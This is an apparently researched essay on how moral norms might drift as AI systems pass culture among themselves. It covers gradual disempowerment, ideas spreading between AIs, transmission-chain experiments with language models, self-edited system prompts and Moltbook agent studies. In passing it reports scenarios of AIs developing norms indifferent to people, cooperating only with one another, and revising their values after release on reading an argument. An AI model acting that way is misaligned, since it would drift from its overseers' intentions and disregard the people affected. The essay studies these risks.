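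Byrnes therefore thinks that language models, as people used them when he wrote, were basically fine, mainly because they imitated humans. He expects imitation to matter less over time. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, and he thinks competition will favour AIs that are more aggressive and more willing to bend rules. He also expects a later kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitation at all. On this view, values could move outside the human range even if no AI ever learned from another.

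Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, raised different objections to Millidge's proposal. He argued that evolution had to give people drives for things such as social status, and that these stay active even when people have eaten. He also suspected that many of the values people put into words are simply the ones that spread well. Millidge replied that the drive for status works through language too, since people gain status by living up to whatever their society values. Both could be right, in which case the drive for status would explain why people adopt values but not which ones.

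Yudkowsky and Soares think that kindness depends on an accident of biology. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess at why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Early humans needed to predict one another, and because their brains were similar, the easiest way was to imagine being the other person. This imagining was not fully separate from their own feelings, so they felt some of the other person's pain. An AI has no toes and does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain from the outside and could predict it accurately without minding it.

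They see culture as a second accident on top of the first. In their reading of history, slavery ended mostly because of Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and sees them as equals. This belief may have spread because it also motivated missionary work. A species with different brains would have reacted differently to each event, and the differences would have accumulated. They conclude that it isn't enough to "raise the AI like a child", because human upbringing has its effects only on human brains.

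We can't tell from one history whether abolition needed Christianity, and Christians had owned slaves for most of their religion's existence. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, concern for distant strangers owes more to a particular tradition than to any strong innate tendency, and AIs learn from text that includes that tradition's writings. An AI might take up universalism as readily as a child does, perhaps more so, because it has no family or tribe to favour. The values most at risk would be those that depend on feelings people seldom need to argue for, such as a parent's love or the horror of seeing someone in pain.

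### Ideas that kill their carriers

Kulveit has also proposed a limit on human culture that does not depend on what people find easy to learn. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, based on a talk, tells the story of Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa. In 1856 she had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease spreading at the time made the prophecy more believable. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle. Within a year or so some 40,000 people had starved, and survivors had to ask the colonists for help.

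As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy now. He compares such ideas to diseases. Very deadly strains of a virus tend to spread poorly because they kill their hosts before they can infect many others. Similarly, an ideology that destroys its own community will disappear with it. The worst ideologies that last usually direct their harm at outsiders.

This limits how bad human culture can get, but only weakly. It would rule out a people generally killing its own infants, but not slavery, conquest or the sacrifice of captives. Kulveit worries that AI could remove even this limit. When a virus lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another, natural selection does not limit how deadly it is to the second species. Similarly, if ideas came to spread mainly between AIs, they could be arbitrarily bad for people and still flourish.

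A calculation with invented numbers shows how the floor works. Suppose each believer converts one person every five years and would normally hold the belief for twenty years, making four converts. If the belief kills believers after ten years, each makes two converts, and if it kills them after five, each makes only one. A belief that killed any faster would die out. If AIs hold the belief and pass it to each other, the number of human deaths no longer affects whether it survives.

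The same calculation helps to answer one of Kulveit's readers, who objected that most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa brains to spread either, so by Kulveit's reasoning the world's culture should have evolved to be as hostile to the Xhosa as possible. Another reader asked why losing a constraint would make ideas hostile instead of indifferent. Only indifference follows, because once human deaths no longer affect how well an idea spreads, causing them doesn't help it spread.

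Indifference could still be dangerous. People who drain a marsh to build houses harm its frogs, usually without hating them. If AIs and humans compete for land or energy, norms that take no account of human needs could likewise do great harm. But while AIs rely on people to maintain their hardware and make spare parts, an idea that killed those people would also stop the machines that spread it. This limit on harmful ideas disappears only when AI systems can keep themselves running.

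The Xhosa case is also a poor example of an idea that died with its carriers. Most Xhosa survived, and one reader noted that they now number more than nine million. People probably stopped believing the prophecy because it made a definite prediction and they saw that the ancestors did not come. Another reader noted that an idea becomes less attractive when people see those who adopt it suffer. This kind of learning can stop a harmful idea before its carriers die out, and it could continue to protect people from harmful ideas that come from AIs. But it works badly for ideas that affect the whole world at once or do their damage slowly.

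Kulveit expects more trouble from ideas that persuade people to devote resources to spreading them through AI than from mass self-destruction, which he does not think is the most likely outcome. His examples are a belief that AIs are humanity's rightful successors, a fashion for merging with machines, and ideologies that claim to have solved morality and demand sacrifices for fairly random causes. It would matter whether people found such ideas appealing, because winning people over would help the ideas spread.

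Some of Kulveit's readers doubted that AI culture would produce such ideas, because the ideas that spread best among language models might exploit the models' peculiarities and be too strange to appeal to humans. Another reader compared AI with social media, which already spreads ideas whether or not the believers prosper, but has not threatened humanity's existence. This reader put the chance that harmful ideas spread by AI would threaten it at about 10%, assuming that people had trustworthy AI advisers. A third argued that the danger requires superhuman persuasion. Kulveit answered that ordinary persuasion can be enough, since the philosopher William MacAskill is not superhumanly persuasive but helped convince a substantial number of people to give money and careers to unselfish causes.

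The objection that offers the most hope for preserving human values is that developers can copy an AI exactly, whereas people cannot pass on their values without changes. AIs that wanted to keep their values would also find it much easier than humans do. One reader thought that this could stop or greatly slow cultural evolution among AIs. Exact copying would prevent drift whatever biases the AI had, but it would also preserve any mistakes in its values. It would work only if developers, or the AIs themselves, chose not to adopt new versions despite their advantages.

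### When AI systems select what spreads

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without a sudden takeover by AI. The floor that human biases set on moral change is one part of this argument. Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to write, choose and read. AI is the first technology that could replace people in all these roles.

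Once AIs help decide what spreads, culture may favour whatever AIs easily understand and pass on. Human limits have shaped culture so thoroughly that people rarely notice them. Kulveit's talk gives the example of cake recipes, which never run to millions of words because no cook could use one that long. Moral rules are limited in a similar way. The landowners and farmers in Illinois kept to simple ratios, whereas two AI agents could divide a harvest by a formula with 300 terms. Such a formula might be fairer than an equal split, but the farmers would find it hard to tell whether it was.

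Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney", a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023, as their example of a pattern that suits machines. Sydney was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and companies trained later models on this text. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

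The Sydney case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI to another through public text. It is weaker evidence that AI culture can escape human selection. People spread the conversations because they found them fascinating, and developers then changed their products to keep Sydney from appearing. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the episode did little harm.

Another of their arguments does not require AIs to have any influence over what counts as appealing. Even if humans remained the only audience, AIs could produce and test ideas far faster than people can. A taste for frightening stories, for example, did limited damage when human storytellers had to invent each one. AIs might discover more gripping conspiracy theories or more absolute moral codes, and societies would have less time to learn how to resist them. Human biases would still select the ideas, but the results could be bad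 for humans.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which human culture flourishes but loses its importance. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In their more extreme outcome, culture develops mainly among AIs, too fast for people to follow, and the old limit on anti-human ideologies no longer holds.

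Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026) defines the cultural part of this process. Memetic capture occurs when AIs gradually displace the ways communities produce, select, pass on and dispute their culture, until culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing and people can no longer recognise what has happened. AIs can displace people as makers of stories and images, as editors who decide what others see, and as the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they believe.

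The last of these matters most for norms. Children learn rules from people who scold them, and adults revise their opinions in arguments with people who disagree. If AIs took over much of this conversation, they would become part of human moral learning, so the values of AIs and people could change together.

Sahoo argues that cultural loss is hard for the people it affects to notice. People notice when they lose a job or a vote, but a change in what they want just feels like wanting something else. This may be true, but it makes capture hard to test for. People who complain about AI's influence have evidently recognised it, and people who don't complain may be either captured or content. Most people who accept same-sex marriage today do not feel that anyone captured them, although their grandparents might have thought someone had.

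As a partial remedy, Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture, a weighted average of four scores: how much popular culture people make, how much of its distribution they control, how much they interact with each other instead of with AIs, and how diverse AI-made culture is. A sharp fall in any one score would prompt a review by regulators, and citizens' assemblies would set binding priorities for AI developers. People could at least measure this influence without having to judge whether their own values had been captured. But the index could not show whether those values had changed, since a society could make all its own films and still come to admire cruelty.

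Sahoo also expects AI to make culture more uniform, because a few languages and regions dominate the training text. Values could narrow in this way without leaving the human moral range, as every society drifted towards the opinions of the best-documented ones.

### Biases that might be worth losing

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives reasons to question whether the human range is worth preserving. Michael Dale, whose model of innate biases explains taboos on meat and incest, and Bradford Saad start from the fact that many AI researchers want to align AI with human preferences. Those preferences include the preferences of sadists, and humanity's moral record is poor. If natural selection distorted some human values, an AI that shared those values would share the distortion.

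Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill, because it favoured values that helped people have descendants, whether or not those values were correct.

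Philosophers have used such arguments against selfishness, the desire for retribution, and the tendency to put human interests above those of other animals. More ambitious versions apply to all moral values. Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial, but add that even unsound ones matter for AI, because an AI might accept them and change its values.

If the narrower arguments succeed, a learner without human biases could be an improvement on human learners. Haidt and Joseph doubted that any upbringing could make people love everyone equally. An AI with no relatives would have less partiality to overcome. It might also take animal suffering seriously more easily, since it would have no taste for meat to give up.

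However, lacking a human bias does not make a learner more accurate. An AI trained on human text learns from people who had the bias. Its new tendencies come from a training process that has no obvious connection with moral truth either, so it may just be biased in a different way. Someone also has to decide which biases are distortions. Dale and Saad warn that an AI that learned to reject prejudice against other species as a product of tribal instincts might then reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason.

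Debunking arguments are probably less likely to change people's values. A philosopher who becomes convinced that evolution alone explains parental love will still run to her crying child. Her feelings limit how far an argument can change her, whether or not the argument is sound. An AI without such feelings might accept the conclusion and act on it in either case. Dale and Saad point out that a model could appear well aligned in training, then encounter a debunking argument after its release and revise its values. Reading would be enough for this to happen, even without a society of other AIs.

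They think keeping evolutionary arguments away from a capable AI is unlikely to work, because the AI could find or reconstruct them. They favour a "parliamentary" approach that gives several moral views a share of influence over what an AI does. This would limit the damage from any one mistaken argument, but people would still have to choose which views to include.

### What could take the place of the biases

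If some human biases are worth keeping, an AI need not have them itself as long as something else influences what it learns in the same way. Human feedback in training is the most direct substitute. When people compare a model's answers and developers reward the answers those people prefer, human sympathy and disgust affect a learner that may feel neither. If people do this for every new model, their preferences filter what each model learns, as innate biases filter what each generation of children learns.

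The philosopher Maarten Boudry compares this process to the domestication of dogs, in a passage that a reader quoted in a comment on Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, so most dogs are friendly. Companies, customers and regulators likewise decide which AIs survive, and they mostly want AIs that are helpful and harmless.

But people can judge an AI's behaviour only when they notice and understand it, which is harder than seeing that a dog bites. Few would feel anything about an obscure rule for sharing computing time among AI agents. Raters would also pass on the distortions Dale and Saad worry about. If AIs took over the rating, human reactions would influence the ratings only through what the AIs had learned about those reactions.

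Human audiences could provide a second filter, since stories, songs and advice have to appeal to people to sell. This filter would not apply to messages that AIs send only to each other. It would also select what people enjoy more reliably than what they could live by. Students were happy to repeat a legend about licking toads, for example, and an AI could produce many entertaining tales of revenge that no reader would want to act out.

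AIs that work together will also have to divide resources, keep agreements and deal with cheats, which are problems that human norms solve. They might therefore develop rules about reciprocity and property without any innate bias towards them. Heyes explains some of the similarities between human societies in the same way. The AIs' norms would only partly match human ones, because AIs don't raise infants or bury their dead, and an AI that can restore itself from a backup has little need for courage.

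Cooperation among AIs would not necessarily protect people either. Byrnes thinks that pressures to cooperate could help if some AIs already cared about humans, but would not make AIs start to care. The AIs' agreements would exclude people who had little to offer or to threaten them with. AIs could behave morally only toward one another, much as the villagers of Wogeo condemned theft only among themselves.

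## Experiments that pass text and values between language models

Researchers can run a transmission chain on a language model much as Bartlett ran one on people. They give the model a text and an instruction, such as to summarise it, then give the result to the model in a new conversation with the same instruction, and repeat this with each new result. Only the text carries over from one conversation to the next. If stories change in the same directions as they do when people pass them on, the model has probably learned human biases in training. Changes in other directions mean that the model has attractors of its own.

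### Human-like biases in an early chatbot

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT stories from five experiments with human participants. They registered the prediction that the model would favour the same content as people had. The model then shortened each story three times in a row and was allowed to leave things out. They ran five of these chains for each experiment.

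The prediction held in all five. One experiment used statements about products such as a running shoe. The model kept warnings of danger, such as a strap that could sprain an ankle, about 52 percentage points more often than other statements. The difference was about 32 points for social over non-social information, 12 points for negative over positive events, and 6 points for details that fitted gender stereotypes over those that did not. When given the story from Bebbington's experiment, the model mostly turned ambiguous events into negative ones, as people had. In one of these events, a man takes an old woman's bag, and he could be helping her or stealing it.

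The model has no body that can be injured, and natural selection never acted on it. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think it picked up the biases from its training text, where subjects such as threats and gossip are overrepresented because of human biases.

Some small differences from the human results fit this explanation. In the human experiment on stereotypes, details that contradicted the stereotype survived better in the early steps, and details that matched it survived better only later. The model favoured the matching details from the first step. It had the whole text in front of it, so it could not forget parts of the story as a person retelling it from memory might. The model also kept gossip better than ordinary social information, which the human participants did not.

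The largest effect may be partly due to good sense. The instructions for the product statements mentioned a friend who wanted to buy the product, and anyone advising a friend would mention the ankles before the smell of the fabric. It is also hard to predict where a longer chain would end up from three steps with one model and one prompt.

### Measuring an attractor

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each, using six models from three companies and 20 human-written starting texts chosen to differ as much as possible. Every step in a chain used the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity (the probability that it is rude or abusive, from 0 to 1), positivity (from −1 to 1), difficulty (roughly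 the years of schooling a reader needs) and length.

To find an attractor, Perez and colleagues compare where the chains start with where they end. They fit a straight line through the results:

value after 50 steps = *I* + *s* × starting value

If the chains preserved a property perfectly, the slope *s* would be 1 and the intercept *I* would be 0. If the starting text made no difference to the outcome, the slope would be 0. They then assume that every further block of 50 steps acts in the same way. The value stops changing at the point *l* that the line maps onto itself, where *l* = *I* + *sl*. Solving this gives the attractor's position:

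*l* = *I*/(1 − *s*)

After *k* blocks of 50 steps, the value is

*l* + *s*ᵏ × (starting value − *l*)

If *s* is between −1 and 1, the second term shrinks towards zero and the chain converges on *l*. Perez and colleagues define the attractor's strength as 1 − *s*. A strength of 0 means no attraction, and a strength of 1 means the chain reaches the attractor within a single block.

If the line for toxicity has an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of 0.2, the attractor is at 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125 and has a strength of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An abusive text that starts at 0.6 falls to 0.22 after 50 steps and 0.144 after 100. A polite text that starts at 0.02 rises to 0.104 and then to about 0.121. Every 50 steps remove 80% of the remaining gap to the attractor, whether the text starts above or below it.

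This is the same equation as in the two-norm model, with *b* as the intercept and 1 − *a* − *b* as the slope. The position is *b*/(*a* + *b*), the long-run share of the ban on spitting, and the strength is *a* + *b*, which sets how fast the valley reaches that share.

However, fitting a straight line can identify only one attractor, and with the two Llama 3 models, the chains' positivity scores split into two clusters. If half the chains ended at 0.9 and half at −0.9, regardless of how they began, the method would report a perfect attractor at 0, where no text had ended up. Perez and colleagues checked their estimates by calculating them from the first ten steps and comparing them with the results after fifty, but they judged the match by eye.

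Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor, but this is a weak result because any slope between −1 and 1 counts as an attractor. The differences in strength are more informative. Attraction was strongest when models continued the text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and quickly fell to nearly zero. Positivity mostly kept its original spread when models only rephrased. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer. The pattern was similar when the researchers used 100 starting texts or reworded the instructions.

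The effect of the instruction matches the difference between faithful copying and reconstruction in human culture. An AI has far more room to introduce its own tendencies when it applies a rule to new cases, or writes guidance based on it, than when it passes the rule on word for word. Since AI agents mostly apply and build on rules, tests of faithful copying would underestimate how far their norms might move.

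Testing a single answer can also mislead. When Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B each wrote texts inspired by a source text, Mistral-7B's were less toxic after one step, but Llama3-8B's were much less toxic after nine. Companies mostly train and test their models on single answers, which would not reveal such a reversal.

### Fine-tuning as a source of bias

A base model has only learned to predict text. Companies then fine-tune it, first on examples of good answers and usually also on judgments about which of two answers is better. Perez and colleagues compared the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. Fine-tuning made the attractor for toxicity stronger but hardly moved it. It shifted the attractor for length towards shorter texts. It also weakened the attractor for difficulty and shifted it towards harder texts.

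They suggest that fine-tuning strengthens attraction where people's preferences are strong and uniform, as with abuse, and weakens it where tastes vary. Two models are too few to establish this. If this is right, human feedback can affect a long chain that no human reads, at least for properties that raters could see in a single answer.

Fine-tuning also affects the opinions a model expresses. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through training and found that their stances on contested topics changed very early, during training on example answers. Later training on preferences between answers changed them little, at least with a standard dataset. The choice of examples made a large difference. Models trained on the WildChat dataset became more neutral, while those trained on the Alpaca dataset more often took a supportive stance. WildChat consists of people's conversations with GPT-3.5,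 which tended to avoid taking sides, so the new models seem to have learned their neutrality from an older one.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares base and fine-tuned versions of three models and reports that fine-tuning shifts their values in different directions. The training text still contributes a good deal, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models form internal representations of moral concerns without any explicit moral training. But in its next training run, a company can replace the tendencies that fine-tuning adds, whereas an innate human bias, such as disgust at other people's spit, may return in every generation of children.

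### A hundred retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran the longest chains, in *Lost Before Translation*. They used one model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told it at each step to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent. For each text, they ran 100 chains of 100 steps. After the last step, the model rewrote the result for a human reader.

The first text was a news report about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. Of the 26 details the researchers tracked, about nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Every chain kept the city's name. Half of the chains had dropped the hedges after one step, so a budget that was "likely to increase" could become one that "would increase". The report shrank from 195 words to about 50, and the final rewriting did not restore any of the lost content.

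A second experiment gives the clearest evidence of an attractor. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly certain. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness and all ended near 4.4, so the tentative ones became firmer and the overconfident ones milder. The opinion polls did not show this movement from both sides. In the rewritten paragraphs, the gap between the firmer and more tentative halves fell from 3.06 points to 0.25. That is a strength of about 0.9 on Perez and colleagues' measure, though over 100 steps instead of 50.

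Moral disagreement was poorly preserved. One text described three views on personal data, each with trade-offs. After 100 steps, an average of fewer than one of the three views remained, and only 59% of the final versions still mentioned trade-offs. Statements about what different people think had often become a framework with numbered points. The model did not argue for any side, and in a separate experiment on housing and campus speech, arguments for and against survived about equally well. The more persuasive arguments on each side survived better than the weaker ones, mainly when all of them appeared in the same text.

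Emotional language faded. The most excited post about changing jobs fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point intensity scale. Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote one post for each of five emotions and used an AI model to classify the emotion expressed in the later versions.

| Emotion in the original post | Still the main emotion after 100 steps | After rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
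| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

In 61% of the AI chains that began with disgust, the judge classified the final version as hopeful. This result stands out because American participants in the human experiments were more likely to pass on disgusting stories. But the judge had to choose one of five emotions, and a bland note about a new job in Seattle probably sounds more like hope than the other four. Separate ratings, which did not force a choice, show a real but smaller change. On a five-point scale, disgust fell from 5.0 to about 1.6, and hope rose from about 1.4 to 3.0.

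The disgust also came from a single post, which expressed moral revulsion at a job rather than disgust at something like spit or rotten food. A person asked to relay only the important parts might have left it out too. Without human chains that follow the same instruction, we can't tell how much of the loss is peculiar to AI. The instruction itself may matter a good deal. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran another AI telephone game under three different instructions, because telling models to be "as accurate as possible" may make messages look more stable than they otherwise would.

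Anger and anxiety persisted through a hundred steps in which AIs passed text to each other, then often turned into hope in the one step written for a person. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that mentioning a human reader activates the model's training to be helpful, which makes its writing more positive. They did not test a base model, which would have shown whether fine-tuning was responsible. Still, people who see only the versions written for them could misjudge what circulates among AIs.

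In several follow-up studies, each with about 200 people, participants read either an original text or its final version. Readers of the original library report answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. Yet people found the final versions of the sweetener paragraphs more credible and trustworthy than the originals. They responded less well to the final versions of the emotional posts. For the more intense of two posts, ratings of how genuine it felt fell from 6.0 to 4.7 out of 7, and readers felt less connected to the writer and less sure that the post would stay with them.

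Readers of the final text about personal data also judged organisations that fail to balance the competing concerns slightly less harshly (5.4 instead of 5.9). Their opinions on practical questions, such as whether to invite a controversial speaker, hardly changed. If Nichols is right that norms last longer when they fit an emotion people already have, moral advice that has passed through many AIs might be easy to believe but influence its readers less. Nobody has tested this over more than one reading.

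### Simulated people with assigned values

Models can also play people who argue with one another. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created about 1,200 characters based on real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each had a country, a job, a family and a position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression. Characters from different parts of the world discussed questions such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. After each conversation, the system added a summary, including any change of mind, to their memories. The average character took part in about six conversations.

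An AI judge assessed the values each character expressed. By the stricter of two standards, fewer than half of the characters showed their assigned values in the first two conversations: 44% of those played by GPT-4o, 45% of those played by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% of those played by Gemma 4, a small open model. After that, only 1.9% to 6.4% of characters drifted from the position they had taken at the start.

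The simulated societies did not preserve the values they were given, even though measured drift was low. Drift was measured from the values characters expressed in their first two conversations, and most departures from the assigned values had already happened by then. The assigned profiles placed 10% of characters in the group with traditional and survival values. By the end, that group contained 18% of characters with GPT-4o, 37% with Gemini and 39% with Gemma. Characters with moderate positions on both scales became much rarer.

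That direction is surprising, because earlier surveys mostly found that language models leaned towards Western, educated and liberal views. The topics may partly explain it, since they were mostly about work, money and access to services. A character who talks about unemployment benefits may sound preoccupied with security whatever else it values.

Some of the mismatch came from the other details in the descriptions. In a smaller test with 82 characters, Atif and colleagues removed everything except the assigned values, and the match rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini. The models may have relied on stereotypes about the character's country or class instead of the values they were told to express. Telling the models to be persuasive also multiplied the odds of a mismatch by between three and five.

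The six conversations are poor evidence about human moral change because the characters did not even start with their assigned values. They do suggest that some assigned moralities fail to take hold at all in language models, much as the instability claim predicts for some norms among people. But the same model, with the same tendencies, played every character throughout, so the conversations could not show what would happen if those tendencies changed.

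### When each model learns from the last

All the chains described so far used fixed models, which did not change between steps. Fixed models suit researchers who want to measure a model's tendencies. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), for example, uses chains of GPT-4 answers on the assumption that they will converge to GPT-4's prior. Drift over generations of AI differs from drift in these chains because each new model may learn from text that earlier ones wrote.

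In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows stronger as models are trained on one another's output. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated. They gave a small model one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that model's output, another fresh copy on the first copy's output, and so on. The trait usually faded or stayed about the same, in some cases for 20 rounds. When the models learned from documents instead of chat answers, the trait grew markedly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials, and this growth usually came with a loss of coherence. For example, one superstitiously optimistic model ended up producing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

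The outcome changed when training continued on the same model, with each round teaching it to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model. Optimism and a mystical, gushing tone then grew from round to round, sometimes to an extreme. When Roe and colleagues instead started each round from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

The difference resembles the one between human generations and a single learner that never dies. Every child starts with much the same innate tendencies, whatever the parents have come to believe, and a fresh copy of the original model provides a similar starting point in the AI experiment. A model that keeps training on itself never returns to that starting point. Some of the drift comes from the experiment's design, which always rewards answers that differ from the original model's, whereas real users might stop preferring a trait once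 it became annoying.

Other studies find convergence after retraining. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) describes chains of models trained on politicians' tweets and then on one another's output. Their output became less extreme, and the shift was larger when the human tweets leaned further to one side. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that retrained models approached a common pattern of grammar and word use, as expected if they were converging to a shared prior. It estimates that they would cover 95% of the distance to that pattern in 17 generations. Filtering the text for quality halved the rate, which would raise the estimate to about 33 generations. The study measured only the structure of language, so it is unknown whether values respond to filtering in the same way.

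AIs can also influence their successors without retraining, by rewriting their instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly edit their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The prompts began empty, and at each revision the model left a message for the next version. All six models repeatedly stated honesty, clarity and curiosity as values, and these remained stable, in one case through more than 100 revisions. The wording kept changing, as it does when people retell the plot of Cinderella. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and the models' makers had already trained all six to describe themselves as honest and helpful.

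### Chains that carry moral rules

Few of these experiments measure norms. Most track toxicity, emotion, opinions or descriptions of values, none of which shows that a group of AIs shares and enforces a rule. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on AI societies. Agents may behave alike because they come from the same model, even if none expects anything of the others, so researchers have to measure those expectations as well as the behaviour to identify a norm.

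Experiments on cooperation are more closely related to morality. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises one by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another. The most successful half survived each round and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. These changes may not be due to selection alone, because the newcomers may also have altered the advice in a consistent direction, which would be attraction. The market study adds a condition without selection to separate the two effects.

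Two other studies combine humans and AIs as a test of limits on moral change would need to, but they use creative stories. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) placed people, GPT-4o or an equal mixture of both in networks of 25 and had them choose and elaborate on one another's stories for 25 rounds. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), a person did one of four tasks (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) in chains where AI did the rest. Nobody appears to have run matched human and AI chains with moral rules.

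Such an experiment could start half its chains with an invented society that bans spitting at meals and half with one that allows it. It could do the same with a rule that involves no disgust, such as a ban on crossing one's forks. Every learner, human or AI, would see the same kind of evidence, such as who got scolded and who did not, then state the rule and produce new examples for the next learner. Learners would not be asked to summarise, because that instruction favours short text and is not part of how children learn morals. They should have to apply the rule as well as repeat it.

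A single step would be enough to measure the switching probabilities. If 500 people learned each version of the spitting rule, an *a* of 0.02 and a *b* of 0.08 would mean about 10 switches away from the ban and 40 towards it, too large a difference to be chance. Longer chains could then test whether the ban's prevalence settles near 80%. The AI part of the experiment would need base models, fine-tuned models and series of models that learn from their predecessors. If both people and base models favoured the ban on spitting over the ban on crossed forks, the models would have picked up the bias from the training text. If fine-tuned models favoured it but base models didn't, the bias would have come from the people who shaped the fine-tuned models' answers.

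Chains that mix people and AIs would show how much human influence it takes to keep a norm in place. Suppose that people have an *a* of 0.1 and a *b* of 0.4, while AIs have no bias and switch 10% of the time in each direction. Human chains would settle at 80% for the ban and AI chains at 50%. If one link in ten, chosen at random, were human, the chains would settle at about 57%. But if the AIs switched only 1% of the time, the same share of humans would bring the chains to about 72%. The more faithfully an unbiased AI copies, the more it preserves people's effect on a norm. Existing chains carry text under strict instructions, so they can't show how faithfully AI agents would copy when they are free to choose what to read and repeat, as they are on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

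## Observations of AI agents talking among themselves

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site for AI agents. An agent is a language model running in software that lets it take actions such as reading web pages and posting messages. The site works like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in communities called submolts, and people are "welcome to observe". Most agents run on a program called OpenClaw, which prompts them every few hours to look at the site and decide whether to post. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), they also have other jobs, such as writing code or acting as personal assistants.

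In the chain experiments, researchers chose what each model read and told it what to do with the text. On Moltbook, agents see one another's posts in a feed and respond without anyone approving each message. If AI systems have their own moral attractors, these should have more opportunity to appear on Moltbook.

The main studies seem to disagree. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reported that governments, markets and a religion appeared within days. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that over the first month, communities developed norms and agents defended them. Yet *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents hardly influenced one another. The longest study, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), found that attention rose and faded much as it does on human sites, but conversations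 stayed shallow.

| Study | Sample | Period | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts | 9 days | Keywords, who replied to whom |
| Li and colleagues | Over 2 million registered agents, many inactive | First weeks | Similarity of posts over time |
| Feng and colleagues | 148,335 agents, 1.04 million posts | 1 month | Recurring formats, complaints, match with stated personas |
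| De Marzo and colleagues | 184,909 active agents, 4.19 million posts | 8 months | Activity, votes, shape of discussions |

### Who founded the lobster religion

The religion, Crustafarianism, treats consciousness as a kind of moulting. It has five tenets and a lobster god called Lorb, and it promises survival through backups of the files that store agents' personalities. It was small, with 153 posts and 51 subscribers. Zhang and colleagues identified governments and markets by searching for keywords, so a post about governance counted even if no agents were governing. Almost half of the submolts became inactive within an hour of their creation.

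People may have been behind much of this. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for signs of human involvement in the timing of posts, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores about 0.25. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running on its own schedule, and a score above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15% looked autonomous and 55% looked human-influenced. The account that announced Crustafarianism posted irregularly. None of the six phenomena that made headlines, which included claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

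These percentages are rough. An agent might post irregularly for technical reasons, and Li's main check on the method is hard to interpret. After a security breach shut the site for 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it reopened, 88% of the agents that posted were irregular, compared with 37% overall, which is consistent with attentive owners coming back first. But Li attributes a rise in regular agents over the following days to their not needing manual reconnection, which contradicts the reasoning behind the check.

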